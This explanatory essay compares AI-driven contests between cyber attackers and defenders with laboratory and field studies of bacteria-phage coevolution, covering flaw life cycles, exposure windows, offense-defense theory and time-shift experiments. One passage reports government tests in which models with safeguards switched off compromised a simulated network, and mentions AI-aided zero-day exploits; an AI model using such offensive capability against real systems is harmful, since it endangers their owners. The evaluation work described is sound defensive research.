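# Predicting the Outcome of AI-Driven Arms Races Between Cyber Attackers and Defenders

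## The contest over software flaws, and what it means for one side to gain

A software flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets someone do what the program should forbid, such as reading another person's files or taking over a machine remotely. Criminals and spies look for flaws they can use to break in, while software companies, independent researchers and security teams look for the same flaws to remove them. People call this contest an arms race because each side adapts to the other, and both sides now use AI systems. Which side those systems help more depends on the stage of a flaw's life at which they are used. It also depends on how one defines winning, and people who disagree about which side gains more are often using different definitions.

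### The life of one flaw

Suppose that in March a programmer adds a feature to a library (ready-made code that other programs include) for opening image files. The new code sets aside memory according to the size a file declares, but the programmer forgets that this size can be false. Opening a file that declares a false size overwrites memory used for something else. Testing doesn't reveal the mistake, because every test image declares its true size. This is an ordinary mistake. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes most of the security problems discovered each year as variants of known patterns.

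The best time to catch the flaw is before the library ships, while outsiders have nothing to attack. Murphy and Stone (2025) mention a real example in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*. Google used AI to find a bug that human reviewers had missed in SQLite, a database engine, and the bug was fixed before the faulty code reached the public.

In the invented case, nobody catches the flaw. The library ships in June, makers of phones and email programs build it into their products, and by winter the faulty code runs on millions of machines whose owners have never heard of it. An attacker can act from June on, but needs an exploit as well as knowledge of the flaw. An exploit is a program or input that uses the flaw to gain access or cause harm. According to CSET, exploiting a simple flaw in a web application often takes a few lines of code. Memory errors like the one in the image library take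 far more work to exploit, partly because modern systems have protections that make such flaws hard to use without removing them.

If an attacker finds a flaw first and quietly exploits it, the flaw is called a zero-day because defenders have had zero days to install a fix. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers, applies the term to any flaw exploited maliciously before a patch was publicly available, so the software's maker may already know about the flaw and be working on it. An attacker who keeps quiet can keep using the exploit for a long time. Some governments deliberately stockpile flaws. Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of science and technology studies at Cornell University, criticizes this practice in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017) because it leaves critical infrastructure open to attack, and she recommends telling the public about flaws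 instead.

The following February, a researcher finds the same flaw and reports it privately to the library's maintainers. They triage the report by checking whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and who should fix it. Around this time the flaw usually gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalog called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. The number consists of the letters CVE, a year and a serial number, and it lets everyone be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Many flaws with CVE numbers are minor, and attackers never exploit most of the flaws in the catalog. Most flaws that developers remove before release never get a number, so the catalog is a poor guide to how many mistakes programmers make.

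The maintainers then write a patch, a change to the software meant to remove the flaw. One common mistake, according to CSET, is to "patch the exploit", which means blocking one route to the flaw but leaving its cause in place. Maintainers can test a patch by trying to exploit the new version, so writing exploits is a useful skill for defenders too. But a failed attempt proves little about the routes that nobody tried.

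In March, a year after the mistake, the maintainers publish the patch. The flaw is now an n-day, where n is the number of days since the fix or the details became public. Attackers who had an exploit still have it, and those who had none can compare the old code with the new to learn where to look. The patch protects a machine only once somebody installs it. The phone maker has to put the new library into its own update, and then the owner has to accept that update. Many owners are slow to do so. Murphy and Stone cite UK government figures in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks of release.

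The important measure for each machine is its exposure window, the time during which a working exploit exists and the machine remains unpatched. If attackers have an exploit 60 days before the fix is released, a machine whose owner installs the patch 2 days after release has a window of 62 days, and a machine whose owner waits 30 days has a window of 90. If attackers finish their exploit 5 days after the fix, the prompt owner's window is zero and the slow owner's is 25 days. Prompt installation therefore shortens the window by about a third in the first case and eliminates it in the second. A new AI tool could likewise have a large effect at one stage and almost none at another.

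### The offense-defense balance

The offense-defense balance, as it is usually called, compares how much attackers must spend to succeed with how much defenders must spend to stop them. The idea comes from military studies, where the historian Basil Liddell Hart proposed it and the political scientist George Quester expanded it. Later writers used it to explain when states can protect themselves without alarming their neighbors. In war, the offense has the advantage when destroying the other army and taking its land is easier than defending one's own. In the First World War the defense had the advantage, and Britain and France found it very hard to push Germany out of France.

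The theory also addresses whether spending in an arms race levels off. Suppose a state must spend *r* dollars to offset each extra dollar that its rival spends. If *r* is one half and one state spends an extra $100, its rival responds with $50, the first state then adds $25, and the total approaches 100/(1 − *r*), or $200. If *r* is 1.5, the responses are $150, $225 and $337.50, and they keep growing until one side runs out of money. Whether a state gains by striking first, given the forces both sides already have, is a separate question.

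Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe applied the idea to cybersecurity in 2019 and found, as Murphy and Stone recount, that extra investment by both sides can favor attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high. Slayton illustrates the intuition that attackers lead with a race in which both sides hunt for flaws scattered at random through a large system. The attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed, and the defenders are unlikely to find every flaw first.

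But Slayton thinks this picture is misleading because it leaves out the organizations that produce and maintain the software. Defenders have complete access to their own systems, can check code before release, and can keep scanning and updating it afterward. She attributes their failures largely to poor management. She proposes comparing the benefit of an attack minus its cost with the benefit of defense minus its cost. All four quantities depend on who is attacking whom and why, so she accepts claims about which side has the advantage only for particular operations between particular adversaries, not for cyberspace as a whole.

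Few forecasts meet that demanding standard, which explains why the argument has lasted so long. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes scholars as leaning toward offense without consensus, then sets the dispute aside for an easier question, how AI might shift the current balance. In this sense, a side gains when the balance moves its way, even if the other side still has the advantage afterwards.

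The term "the defender" also covers several parties. Even if the maintainers of the image library do everything right, the owner of an unpatched server will still lose. Murphy and Stone distinguish "leading-edge" organizations, such as the largest technology companies, from "trailing-edge" ones that run old software, understaff their security teams and patch late. An estimate of what defenders could achieve with enough investment is of little use for judging a company that does not invest.

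### Three measures that can disagree

The cost of a working exploit is the measure closest to the military idea. Most of that cost has been skilled labor. In a 2017 study that Murphy and Stone cite, Ablon and Bogart put the average time to turn a flaw into an exploit at about three weeks. If AI cuts this to a day, attackers gain, but so do defenders who want to test a patch.

The effect of cheaper exploits depends on the targets. Murphy and Stone start from a simple economic model in which an attacker goes ahead when the expected return exceeds the cost, or *p* × *V* > *C*, where *p* is the chance of success, *V* the payoff and *C* the cost. Suppose an attack on a small company has a one-in-ten chance of yielding $20,000. The expected return is $2,000, so the attacker leaves the company alone if the attack costs $5,000 but goes ahead if it costs $500. Murphy and Stone add that the shortage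 of trained people and the risk of arrest have held attacks down further than the formula implies. They conclude that attackers have been short of labor, not vulnerable companies, and therefore expect AI to bring many more attacks.

A second measure is the number of flaws exploited per month, though these counts are hard to interpret. Google's researchers tracked 90 zero-days in 2025, below the record of 100, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Threat Intelligence Group warns enterprise systems increasingly targeted by zero-day exploits* (2026). VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploitation, looked at flaws that AI tools had discovered and found that attackers had exploited just 1% of them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). Through the first half of 2026, these flaws were no more or less likely to be exploited than others (CyberScoop's *AI-assisted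 security tools are finding more bugs* covers the same analysis).

A steady share is compatible with a rising count, since 1% of 1,000 flaws is 10 and 1% of 5,000 is 50. VulnCheck's figure also leaves out attackers who use AI to exploit flaws that people discovered. That omission may partly explain why Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery. All of these numbers depend on detection, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that an observed rise in attacks may partly reflect defenders who have become better at noticing them. Because the count is of flaws, an attacker who uses one flaw against ten thousand companies adds only one to it.

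Most people care about harm, but it is the hardest of the three to measure. Companies see only part of it because, as Murphy and Stone observe, they are rarely liable for what customers lose when thieves take their details. Harm can also be small when the technical achievement is large. Stuxnet, a malicious program that sabotaged machinery in Iran's nuclear enrichment plants, used several exploits but set the nuclear program back by less than three months. Slayton estimates that it probably cost the attackers, the United States and Israel, far more than it cost Iran, mostly because they needed inside knowledge of the plant. Yet both sides valued the nuclear program so highly that, by her estimate, attacking and defending it were each worth the money. Stuxnet would therefore count as a win for the defense if judged only by cost, but as a win for the offense if judged by the number of zero-days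 exploited.

The measures can also disagree in the other direction. If AI makes attacks cheap enough to reach small companies, attackers can use the same old flaws against them, so the cost falls and the harm grows while the monthly count stays flat. Or better protections could make exploits so expensive that attackers save their few good ones for a product that millions of people use. The harm may then grow even though the cost rises and the count falls.

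### AI on both sides in December 2026

On the attacking side, AI systems can now find unknown flaws, write exploits and carry out an intrusion from start to finish. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, had compromised a well-protected simulated company network without human help. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* records a sharp improvement in tests on real software and hardware, though the model solved none of the tasks in the hardest category. Criminals already have some of these capabilities. In May 2026 Google described the first attacker it had caught with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop. Defenders use closely related systems. Google Cloud lists several tools the company uses to find and fix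 flaws, Anthropic and Microsoft have their own search programs, and *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how the British government is trying out frontier models to defend its departments.

The benefits may not arrive at the same time. Francis deSouza, who runs Google Cloud's security products, expects developers eventually to use these abilities as they write code, making it harder to exploit than ever. Before then, he foresees "a critical window of risk" while defenders are still repairing existing software (deSouza, 2026, *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*). Google sells security services and so has an interest in the warning, but the reasoning holds regardless, because developers can use a better tool on new code as soon as the tool appears, while someone has to go back and patch the old code.

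### Why experiments on microbes come into it

Similar contests occur between living things. Biologists call it coevolution when two opponents repeatedly adapt to each other. Often one is a parasite, an organism that lives on or in another at its expense, and the other is its host. For example, a phage is a virus whose hosts are bacteria. To infect a bacterium, the phage must attach to a particular structure on the cell's surface. A mutation in the bacterium that alters this structure can prevent the phage from attaching, and a later mutation in the phage can let it attach again.

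The comparison to patches and exploits is loose, since bacteria don't plan or report flaws. But these contests are useful because biologists can experiment on them. Nobody can rerun the software attacks of 2026 without AI and compare the results, and many of the participants hide what they do. With microbes, a researcher can start a dozen flasks from the same ancestors and see whether the contest takes the same course in each, then change one condition, such as the food supply, and start again. Bacteria go through hundreds of generations in a couple of months, so the results come quickly.

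Researchers can also freeze samples along the way, thaw them later and test the parasites of one month against the hosts of another. This shows whether both sides have kept their gains or whether each has only kept up with its current opponent while losing ground against older ones. In software, anyone can test a modern attack on old versions of programs, which survive in archives, but nobody can test a modern program against the attackers of 2015 with only the knowledge and tools they had then.

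## Two patterns of coevolution in laboratory bacteria and viruses

In a coevolution experiment, a researcher puts bacteria and phages in a flask of nutrient broth, where the bacteria multiply and the phages attack them. Most of these experiments use lytic phages, which reproduce inside a cell and then burst it, so the bacteria are under strong pressure to evolve resistance. Every day or two, the researcher moves a small sample of the mixture into fresh broth and freezes some of the rest. If a hundredth of the culture goes into each new flask, the bacteria have to double between six and seven times to regain their old numbers. *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space* (Gandon, Buckling and colleagues, 2008) counts two transfers as about 14 bacterial generations, which fits this estimate.

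The researcher needs the frozen samples because comparing the two sides on a single date reveals very little. Suppose phages infect 10% of the bacteria in week one and 10% in week ten. Neither side may have changed, or both may have changed a great deal and their gains cancelled out. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen named the second possibility after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that "it takes all the running you can do, to keep in the same place". Biologists use the name in two ways. Gandon and colleagues apply it to any contest in which both sides must keep changing to avoid falling behind. Dennehy (2012), in *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?*, reserves it for contests that cycle.

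### The time-shift test

Researchers can detect hidden change in one side by testing it against an unchanging version of the other. For instance, after myxoma virus had spread among wild rabbits, researchers took virus samples from different years and measured how many rabbits each one killed. They used a single reference line of rabbits for every test, so any difference in deaths had to come from the virus.

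A time-shift test applies the same idea to both sides. The researcher thaws bacteria from one date, grows them in a layer of soft agar and adds drops of phages from earlier dates, the same date and later dates. A clear spot means that phages killed the bacteria there. Repeating this with many bacterial samples gives the proportion of samples that each batch of phages can infect. The time shift is the date of the phages minus the date of the bacteria, so it is negative for phages from the bacteria's past and positive for phages from their future.

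In arms-race dynamics, both sides keep what they gained. Phages from the bacteria's past infect them poorly, phages from their future infect them well, and the difference grows with the length of the time shift. A graph of the proportion infected against the time shift therefore slopes upward, and *Using Microbial Microcosms to Study Host–parasite Coevolution* interprets a steeper slope as faster phage evolution.

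In fluctuating-selection dynamics, each side adapts to its current opponent and loses ground against older ones, and the line goes up and down. Gandon and colleagues mention an example in a patient who caught hepatitis C in 1977. Over the following years, the virus changed while the patient's immune system produced new antibodies against it. Blood plasma from 1990 could neutralize neither the 1977 virus nor the 1990 virus. Plasma taken a year later neutralized the 1990 virus but still had no effect on the 1977 virus.

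### Why one infection scheme escalates and the other cycles

Biologists often explain the two patterns in terms of which parasites can infect which hosts. In the gene-for-gene scheme, which Harold Flor worked out by studying flax and a fungus that attacks it, a host can collect defenses and a parasite can collect counters that each cancel one defense. A parasite loses nothing by having more counters than it needs. In the table below, 1 means the phage infects the bacterium and 0 means it fails.

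| Gene-for-gene | Phage with no counters | Phage with counter 1 | Phage with counters 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium with no defenses | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bacterium with defense 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bacterium with defenses 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The process starts in the top left corner, with undefended bacteria and phages that have no counters. Every bacterium is vulnerable, so a mutant with defense 1 survives while its neighbors die, and its descendants take over. The original phages now have almost nothing to infect, but a mutant phage with counter 1 can infect the new bacteria, and it takes over too. Defense 2 then spreads among the bacteria, followed by counter 2 among the phages. Each new type keeps its predecessor's abilities and adds one, so the first phage infects one type of bacterium, the second infects two and the third infects all three. A time-shift test on these populations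 would give the rising line of an arms race.

The zeros in the table are a simplification, since a defense may only reduce the chance of infection. Ashby, Gupta and Buckling (2014), in *Spatial Structure Mitigates Fitness Costs in Host-Parasite Coevolution*, multiply the chance by a number σ, between 0 and 1, for each defense that the parasite cannot counter, so *d* such defenses multiply it by σ to the power *d*. If σ is 0.1, two uncountered defenses cut the chance to a hundredth of its original value. The table shows the case where σ is zero.

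In the matching-alleles scheme a parasite has to match its host exactly, like a key in a lock. (An allele is one of the variants of a gene.) Dennehy describes the match as a disguise, because the host fails to recognize a matching parasite as foreign. No phage is better overall than any other:

| Matching alleles | Phage A | Phage B | Phage C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bacterium B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
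| Bacterium C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

How well a type does here depends on how common its opponents are. Suppose 60% of the bacteria are type A, 30% type B and 10% type C, and the three phages start equally common. In each round, each phage first multiplies in proportion to the share of bacteria it can infect. Each bacterial type then loses a fraction of its cells equal to the share of phages that can infect it.

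In the first round the phages go from equal thirds to 60%, 30% and 10%. For every 100 bacteria, type A loses 60% of its 60 cells and keeps 24, type B keeps 21 of its 30 and type C keeps 9 of its 10. Type A now makes up 44% of the 54 survivors, type B 39% and type C 17%. After the second round type B is the most common, with 47%. Phage B's share then rises, and after the fourth round type C leads with 58%. By the seventh round type A is the most common again, and after the eighth the shares are 53%, 33% and 14%, close to their starting values. Without any mutation, each of the three types has been the most common in turn, because a phage that specializes in the most common bacterium soon makes that bacterium less common. Biologists call this negative frequency-dependent selection, which favors whichever type is rare.

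The gene-for-gene table can produce cycles too. Once phages with both counters are everywhere, a bacterium gains nothing from its defenses. If those defenses also slow its growth, undefended bacteria outgrow it. Phages with fewer counters can then do well because they can infect these bacteria without the slower reproduction that extra counters bring. Ashby and colleagues credit this prediction to an earlier model by Akira Sasaki, in which both sides swing between narrow and broad types. *Multi-mode fluctuating selection in host-parasite coevolution* (Ashby and Boots, 2017) distinguishes these swings from the cycles among exact matches that the second table produces.

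For the same reason, a researcher cannot tell which pattern is under way from a table for a single date, and has to compare samples from different dates. Dennehy cites an analysis of 37 experimental studies in which the infections formed the nested, staircase shape of the gene-for-gene table. But *Network structure and local adaptation in coevolving bacteria-phage interactions* reports that shape for two kinds of phage, one with a record of arms races and the other of fluctuating selection. Both kinds also came to infect more hosts over time.

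### An arms race that slowed down

In early laboratory experiments, coevolution between bacteria and phages stopped too soon to show either pattern. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* (Koskella and Brockhurst, 2014) reports that it lasted between half a cycle and one and a half cycles of resistance and counter-adaptation in these experiments, which mostly used the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, before a resistant bacterium appeared that the phages could not overcome.

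Angus Buckling and Paul Rainey got much further in 2002 with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a phage called Φ2. They let several separate populations of the pair coevolve, then tested the bacteria against phages from up to 30 transfers (roughly 200 bacterial generations) earlier or later. Phages from the past infected fewer of the bacteria than contemporary phages did, and phages from the future infected more. Gandon and colleagues judge these results consistent with an arms race. Later bacteria resisted more kinds of phage, and later phages infected more kinds of bacteria.

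In 2003 Michael Brockhurst, Buckling, Rainey and a fourth colleague tested the same pair over shifts of only two transfers, or about 14 generations, and also found that future phages did better than past ones. This shows that the phages were evolving, but shifts that short couldn't show on their own that the gains would last.

In *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection* (2011), Hall and colleagues followed the same bacterium and phage for longer, over sixty rounds of transfer, or more than 400 bacterial generations. They measured which phages could infect which bacteria and sequenced the phage gene for the tail fiber, the part that attaches to the cell. Koskella and Brockhurst describe two phases in the results. For the first 200 to 250 generations, new resistance mutations swept through the bacteria and new mutations in the phages restored infection, as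 in the gene-for-gene table. After about 250 generations, the bacteria stopped evolving resistance to a wider range of phages, and the phages stopped evolving to infect a wider range of bacteria. Instead, types with different strengths and weaknesses rose and fell in frequency.

Hall and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the growing disadvantage of being a generalist, meaning a type that can infect or resist many opponents. Dennehy points to evidence against another explanation, that the microbes had run out of useful mutations. Some populations contained phages that could infect every bacterium in the tests, and some contained bacteria that could resist every phage, but these types did not take over. Hall and colleagues also found fluctuating selection throughout the experiment. It became more important as the arms race faded, so the balance between the two processes shifted gradually.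 In *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues (2014) found that giving the microbes more food moved the balance the other way.

Buckling and Rainey's longest shifts covered about 200 generations, and the arms race in the later experiment lasted for 200 to 250. Their result was correct for the period they tested. But anyone who extrapolated the trend would have predicted that phages would keep evolving to infect a wider range of bacteria, and bacteria to resist a wider range of phages, and would soon have been wrong.

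### How the spacing of the samples changes the answer

A short test can also make a contest with no lasting gains look like an arms race. Early in a cycle, the parasites are catching up with a host type that has recently become common, so later parasites do better than earlier ones. *Coevolutionary theory of hosts and parasites* gives this as a reason why fluctuating selection is hard to detect.

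Gandon and colleagues worked out the effect for a simple case with two types on each side. The share of each host type rises and falls in a regular wave, and the parasites follow the same wave with a delay. The average proportion of hosts that the parasites can infect is then

*W* = 1/2 + *A* × *A′* × cos(*C* − 2π*D*/*T*)

where *A* and *A′* are the sizes of the swings in hosts and parasites, *T* is the length of a cycle and *D* is the time shift. The delay *C* is an angle, with 2π standing for a whole cycle. Take swings of 0.3 on both sides, a cycle of ten years and parasites that run one year behind their hosts. The only thing that differs between the rows of the next table is how far apart the researcher takes the samples.

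| Gap between samples | Parasites from the hosts' past | Parasites from the same date | Parasites from the hosts' future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 53% | 57% | 59% |
| 5 years | 43% | 57% | 43% |
| 10 years | 57% | 57% | 57% |

When samples are taken a year apart, infection rises steadily from past to future, as it would in an arms race. The cycle is clear in samples taken five years apart. After ten years, both sides are back where they were, so a researcher comparing samples that far apart might conclude that nothing had evolved.

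Pooling samples causes a milder problem. Researchers who collect old parasites from mud, for example, get several years' worth in each layer. According to the same model, pooling makes the rises and falls smaller but doesn't change their shape. If each sample covers half a cycle, they shrink to about 40% of their true size, which makes them easier to miss in a small experiment.

A team led by Ellen Decaestecker revived water fleas and their bacterial parasites from layers of pond sediment that spanned roughly 30 years, long enough to show a peak in infectivity. The parasites infected water fleas of their own time better than those from either earlier or later layers, which an arms race cannot explain. In the model, parasites do best on hosts of their own time only if they lag behind the hosts by less than a quarter of a cycle. Gandon and colleagues therefore inferred that the parasites could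 evolve faster than the water fleas, or were under stronger pressure to do so.

The remedy is to test several dates in each direction, over a period longer than one cycle, but researchers rarely know in advance how long a cycle lasts. Any finding of an arms race is therefore provisional, since the line might have turned down at the next date. A clear fall at long shifts is stronger evidence, because an arms race should not produce one.

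The observed pattern also depends on whether researchers measure genes or abilities, and both measurements can be accurate. *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics* (Jdeed, Kravchuk and Tikunova, 2025) describes a hybrid of the two patterns called leapfrog dynamics. Many types from early in the contest survive in small numbers, and occasionally a rare one with a broader range replaces the dominant type. A count of genotypes (genetic types) shows them rising and falling, as in fluctuating selection, while an infection test on the same samples shows resistance and infectivity increasing, as in an arms race.

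### Phages and bacteria in horse chestnut leaves

The same test can give a less clear answer outdoors, where conditions are more complex than in a flask. The biologist Britt Koskella applied it to the leaves of horse chestnut trees, which contain many species of bacteria along with phages that kill them. *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere* (Koskella and Parr, 2015) describes how the leaves were collected. (The phyllosphere is the part of a plant above the ground, as a habitat for microbes.) Researchers picked two leaves from each of eight trees in an Oxfordshire park on four dates between June and September 2011. They sterilized the outside of the leaves so that only the microbes inside remained, then froze the leaves.

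Koskella published the first test in 2014, using phages from September against bacteria from September and each of the earlier months. The phages did best on bacteria from about a month before. They did worse on bacteria from the beginning of the season, which points to fluctuating selection. We would also expect phages to do best on recent hosts if they lag slightly behind them, as the parasites do in the ten-year example. The advantage held only for bacteria from the same tree, so the August bacteria were not simply weak.

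Koskella and Parr then reversed the test. They revived 737 of 768 samples of bacteria from September and exposed them to 32 batches of phages, one for each tree and month. A third of the bacteria were vulnerable to at least one batch. This time the result looked like an arms race, because the September bacteria resisted phages from every earlier month better than they resisted September's own and showed no sign of weakness against the oldest. They were also more resistant to July's phages than July's bacteria had been.

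The tests across dates show that the microbial communities changed a good deal over the summer. Yet about 90% of the bacteria resisted the phages from their own tree and month in July, and 89% did in September. These two figures are a good example of Van Valen's point, because they would not have revealed the change on their own.

It is odd for the two sides of one contest to follow different patterns, but the short study period of four months might explain it. Phages in these leaves typically reproduce in less than an hour and bacteria in less than a day, according to *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* (Penczykowski, Laine and Koskella, 2015). Four months may therefore cover many more generations of phages than of bacteria, in which case only the phages would have had time to lose old abilities.

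To check this, Dewald-Wang, Parr and colleagues (2022), in *Multiyear Time-Shift Study of Bacteria and Phage Dynamics in the Phyllosphere*, returned to the same eight trees and compared late-summer samples from four successive years, 2011 to 2014. They tested 3,072 bacteria, each against its own tree's phages from all four years, making 12,288 pairings. The bacteria had generally kept their resistance to older phages, which they should have lost if the window had been too short. Bacteria from 2013 and 2014 tended to resist past phages better than later ones, while phages from those two years were worse at infecting bacteria from the distant past than bacteria from their own year.

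The difference between the two sides thus also appeared in a much longer test. But although the test included many pairings, only 163 of the bacteria, or 5.3%, were vulnerable to any of the phages, so the patterns are based on few infections. Phages may also weaken in a refrigerator, which would make bacteria look resistant to old ones. Dewald-Wang and colleagues got similar results after leaving out the oldest phages, but they still think storage probably accounts for part of the difference.

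The mixture of species is harder to deal with. The bacteria in a flask at week ten descend from those of week one, but those in a leaf may belong to a different species that the earlier phages could never infect. The test would record them as resistant even though they had evolved no defense. Dewald-Wang and colleagues looked at the three most common groups of bacteria separately and found the arms-race pattern only in *Pseudomonas*, the group that includes the bacterium in Buckling and Rainey's flasks.

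## What stops escalation, and which side leads when it stops

The arms race between *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and its phage faded after about 250 generations, and Hall and colleagues attributed this to the growing disadvantage of being a generalist. Other pairs of bacteria and phages stopped escalating much sooner, and some hardly escalated at all. When escalation stops, the two sides may keep cycling, or one may stay ahead.

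### The cost of resistance

Phages attach to structures that bacteria need for other purposes. Some attach to pili, hair-like appendages that certain bacteria use to move or cling to surfaces. A bacterium that loses its pili escapes these phages but can no longer use them to move or cling.

Biologists measure this cost by growing resistant and sensitive bacteria together without phages. The relative fitness of the resistant type is

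*W* = ln(*R*₁/*R*₀) / ln(*S*₁/*S*₀)

where *R*₀ and *R*₁ are the numbers of resistant bacteria at the start and end, and *S*₀ and *S*₁ are the numbers of sensitive ones. A value of 1 means that resistance costs nothing. If *W* is 0.84, resistant bacteria double 8.4 times while sensitive ones double ten times, so their share of the population falls from a half to about a quarter.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used this measure in *Trade-offs between receptor modification and fitness drive host-bacteriophage co-evolution* to investigate why the same phage dies out in some populations and survives in others. They grew three strains of *Salmonella* with one phage for 30 days. One strain, S187, eliminated the phage after six days, while the other two still coexisted with it at the end. Fully resistant bacteria had a relative fitness of 0.93 in S187, compared with 0.89 and 0.84 in the other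 strains. In those two strains, partial resistance barely reduced fitness (to 0.98 and 0.99), so bacteria could gain some protection without blocking the phage completely.

In the *Salmonella* experiment, the phage died out where full resistance reduced the bacteria's fitness least. This doesn't fit a common expectation. *Phage therapy for Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a review, predicts that an arms race will increasingly reduce fitness until one side dies out. But three strains are too few to isolate the effect of reduced fitness, because about 2 in 10,000 S187 cells also became resistant per day, roughly 20 times the rate in the other strains.

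After the phage disappeared, sensitive bacteria recovered to 52% of the S187 population by day 30. When Chen and colleagues added fresh phages every day in a separate test, fully resistant bacteria took over in all three strains, within 3 days in S187 and 12 and 24 days in the other two. The disadvantages of resistance therefore seem to limit its spread only when phages become scarce enough for sensitive bacteria to survive.

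The same kind of resistance can reduce fitness much more in one environment than in another. Pedro Gómez and Angus Buckling let *P. fluorescens* and Φ2 coevolve in soil and found fluctuating selection from the start, whereas the same pair had shown an arms race in broth. According to Koskella and Brockhurst, bacteria that evolved resistance in broth were as fit as their sensitive ancestor, but those that evolved it in soil were 36% less fit. The harm from resistance may not show up in the laboratory at all. Dennehy describes a plant bacterium that loses its pili to escape a phage and grows just as well in a flask, although in the wild it needs those pili to attach to leaves.

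The measured fitness cost of resistance depends on the test, even in the laboratory. *Fitness costs of phage-driven resistance mutations in Salmonella Enteritidis populations* reports that resistant strains grew about as well as the original strain when each grew alone. But in direct competition, a mutant lacking one gene had a relative fitness of 0.70 after 8 hours and 0.91 after 24.

Some drawbacks of resistance also fade, and a drawback that fades quickly cannot stop an arms race for long. In *Coevolutionary analysis of Pseudomonas syringae–phage interactions to help with rational design*, resistant bacteria sampled after 25 hours grew worse than untreated ones, but those sampled after 66 hours grew equally well, presumably because further mutations had repaired the damage. Jdeed and colleagues cite *E. coli* that were still resistant to phage T6 after 45,000 generations.

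Phages often face a trade-off too. In a twelve-day experiment that Jdeed and colleagues describe, phages generally evolved to infect more types of bacteria but reproduced more slowly. The exceptions were some of the phages that alternated between coevolving bacteria and unchanging ancestral ones, which became more infective without slowing down.

Lopez Pascua and colleagues modeled mathematically how the size of the cost affects the pattern. At high costs, both sides evolve the narrowest possible range, so bacteria resist few phages and phages infect few bacteria. As costs fall, the ranges settle at an intermediate level or several types coexist. At still lower costs, the ranges rise and fall in cycles, and at the lowest costs both sides evolve the widest range, as in an arms race.

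Their experiment covered part of this scale. They let *P. fluorescens* and Φ2 coevolve in six populations with plenty of food and six with little, and tested 14,400 pairings of bacteria and phages from each population. Five of the well-fed populations showed an arms race, compared with two of the poorly fed ones. In three other poorly fed populations, the ranges rose and fell. With more food, resistance reduces the bacteria's fitness less, but there are also more bacteria, so they encounter phages more often. The experiment could not separate these effects, and in the model either one alone can produce the shift.

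### Resistance that phages cannot overcome

The early experiments with *E. coli* ended after half a cycle to one and a half cycles. In the shortest, the phages never overcame the bacteria's first resistance, and in the longest they overcame the first but not the second. The bacteria had usually altered or lost the receptor, the surface molecule to which the phage attaches, and this was a greater obstacle than any loss of fitness.

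In 1985 Richard Lenski and Bruce Levin explained this by arguing that useful mutations should be much more common in bacteria than in phages. Many different mutations can alter a receptor or stop a bacterium from making it, but a phage needs one of the few mutations that let it attach to the altered receptor or to a different one.

Dennehy reports their estimate of how long such a phage mutant would take to appear. In a 15-milliliter culture with a million phages per milliliter, the whole phage population would produce 0.000016 suitable mutants per hour, so the average wait would be 62,500 hours, or just over seven years. The estimate is very sensitive to its inputs. Ten times as many phages would cut the wait to under nine months, and a mutation rate a thousand times higher would cut it to less than three days.

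Bacteria can win in this sense without eliminating the phages. Spanakis (1981) found in *Coevolution in Model Ecosystems with Escherichia coli and Coliphage Lambda-virulent* that the evolution of resistant bacteria reduced the number of phages, but many persisted. According to Dennehy, this may be because some sensitive bacteria survive in films on the walls of the vessel and support a small phage population. When Schrag and Mittler prevented these films by regularly moving the culture to a new vessel, the phages died out. The survival of phages therefore doesn't prove that coevolution is continuing.

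Lenski and Levin thought the difference in potential between bacteria and phages set a fundamental limit on their arms races, but later experiments contradict this. The marine bacterium *Synechococcus* and its phage went through at least four cycles in six months. The difference also exists in *P. fluorescens*, where a single mutation can make the bacterium resistant to many phages, while the phage Φ2 needs several successive mutations to infect many bacteria. Yet their arms race lasted much longer than those in the early studies.

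Koskella and Brockhurst suspect that the early experiments used unsuitable organisms. The *E. coli* strain had spent many years in laboratories and had defects in its surface molecules, and its phages had adapted closely to it. The pairs that coevolved for longer used bacteria recently collected from a leaf, the ocean and a disease outbreak. One exception is the old laboratory strain's long arms race with the phage lambda, which followed lambda's evolving to use a new receptor. This suggests that a phage can escape the limit if it can evolve to use another receptor, but the comparison covers only a few pairs.

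The *Salmonella* experiment produced both outcomes. Phages from the coexisting populations could infect some fully resistant bacteria, though 43 to 350 times less efficiently. But neither the original phage nor any evolved phage could infect the resistant bacteria from S187. Chen and colleagues trace this resistance to mutations that remove the receptor. Similarly, *Phage receptor specificity drives cross-resistance patterns and governs fitness trade-offs* reports that phages formed no clear spots on *Salmonella* without the receptor genes. When any of four other genes was deleted, the affected phages still formed 4% to 73% of the usual number of spots.

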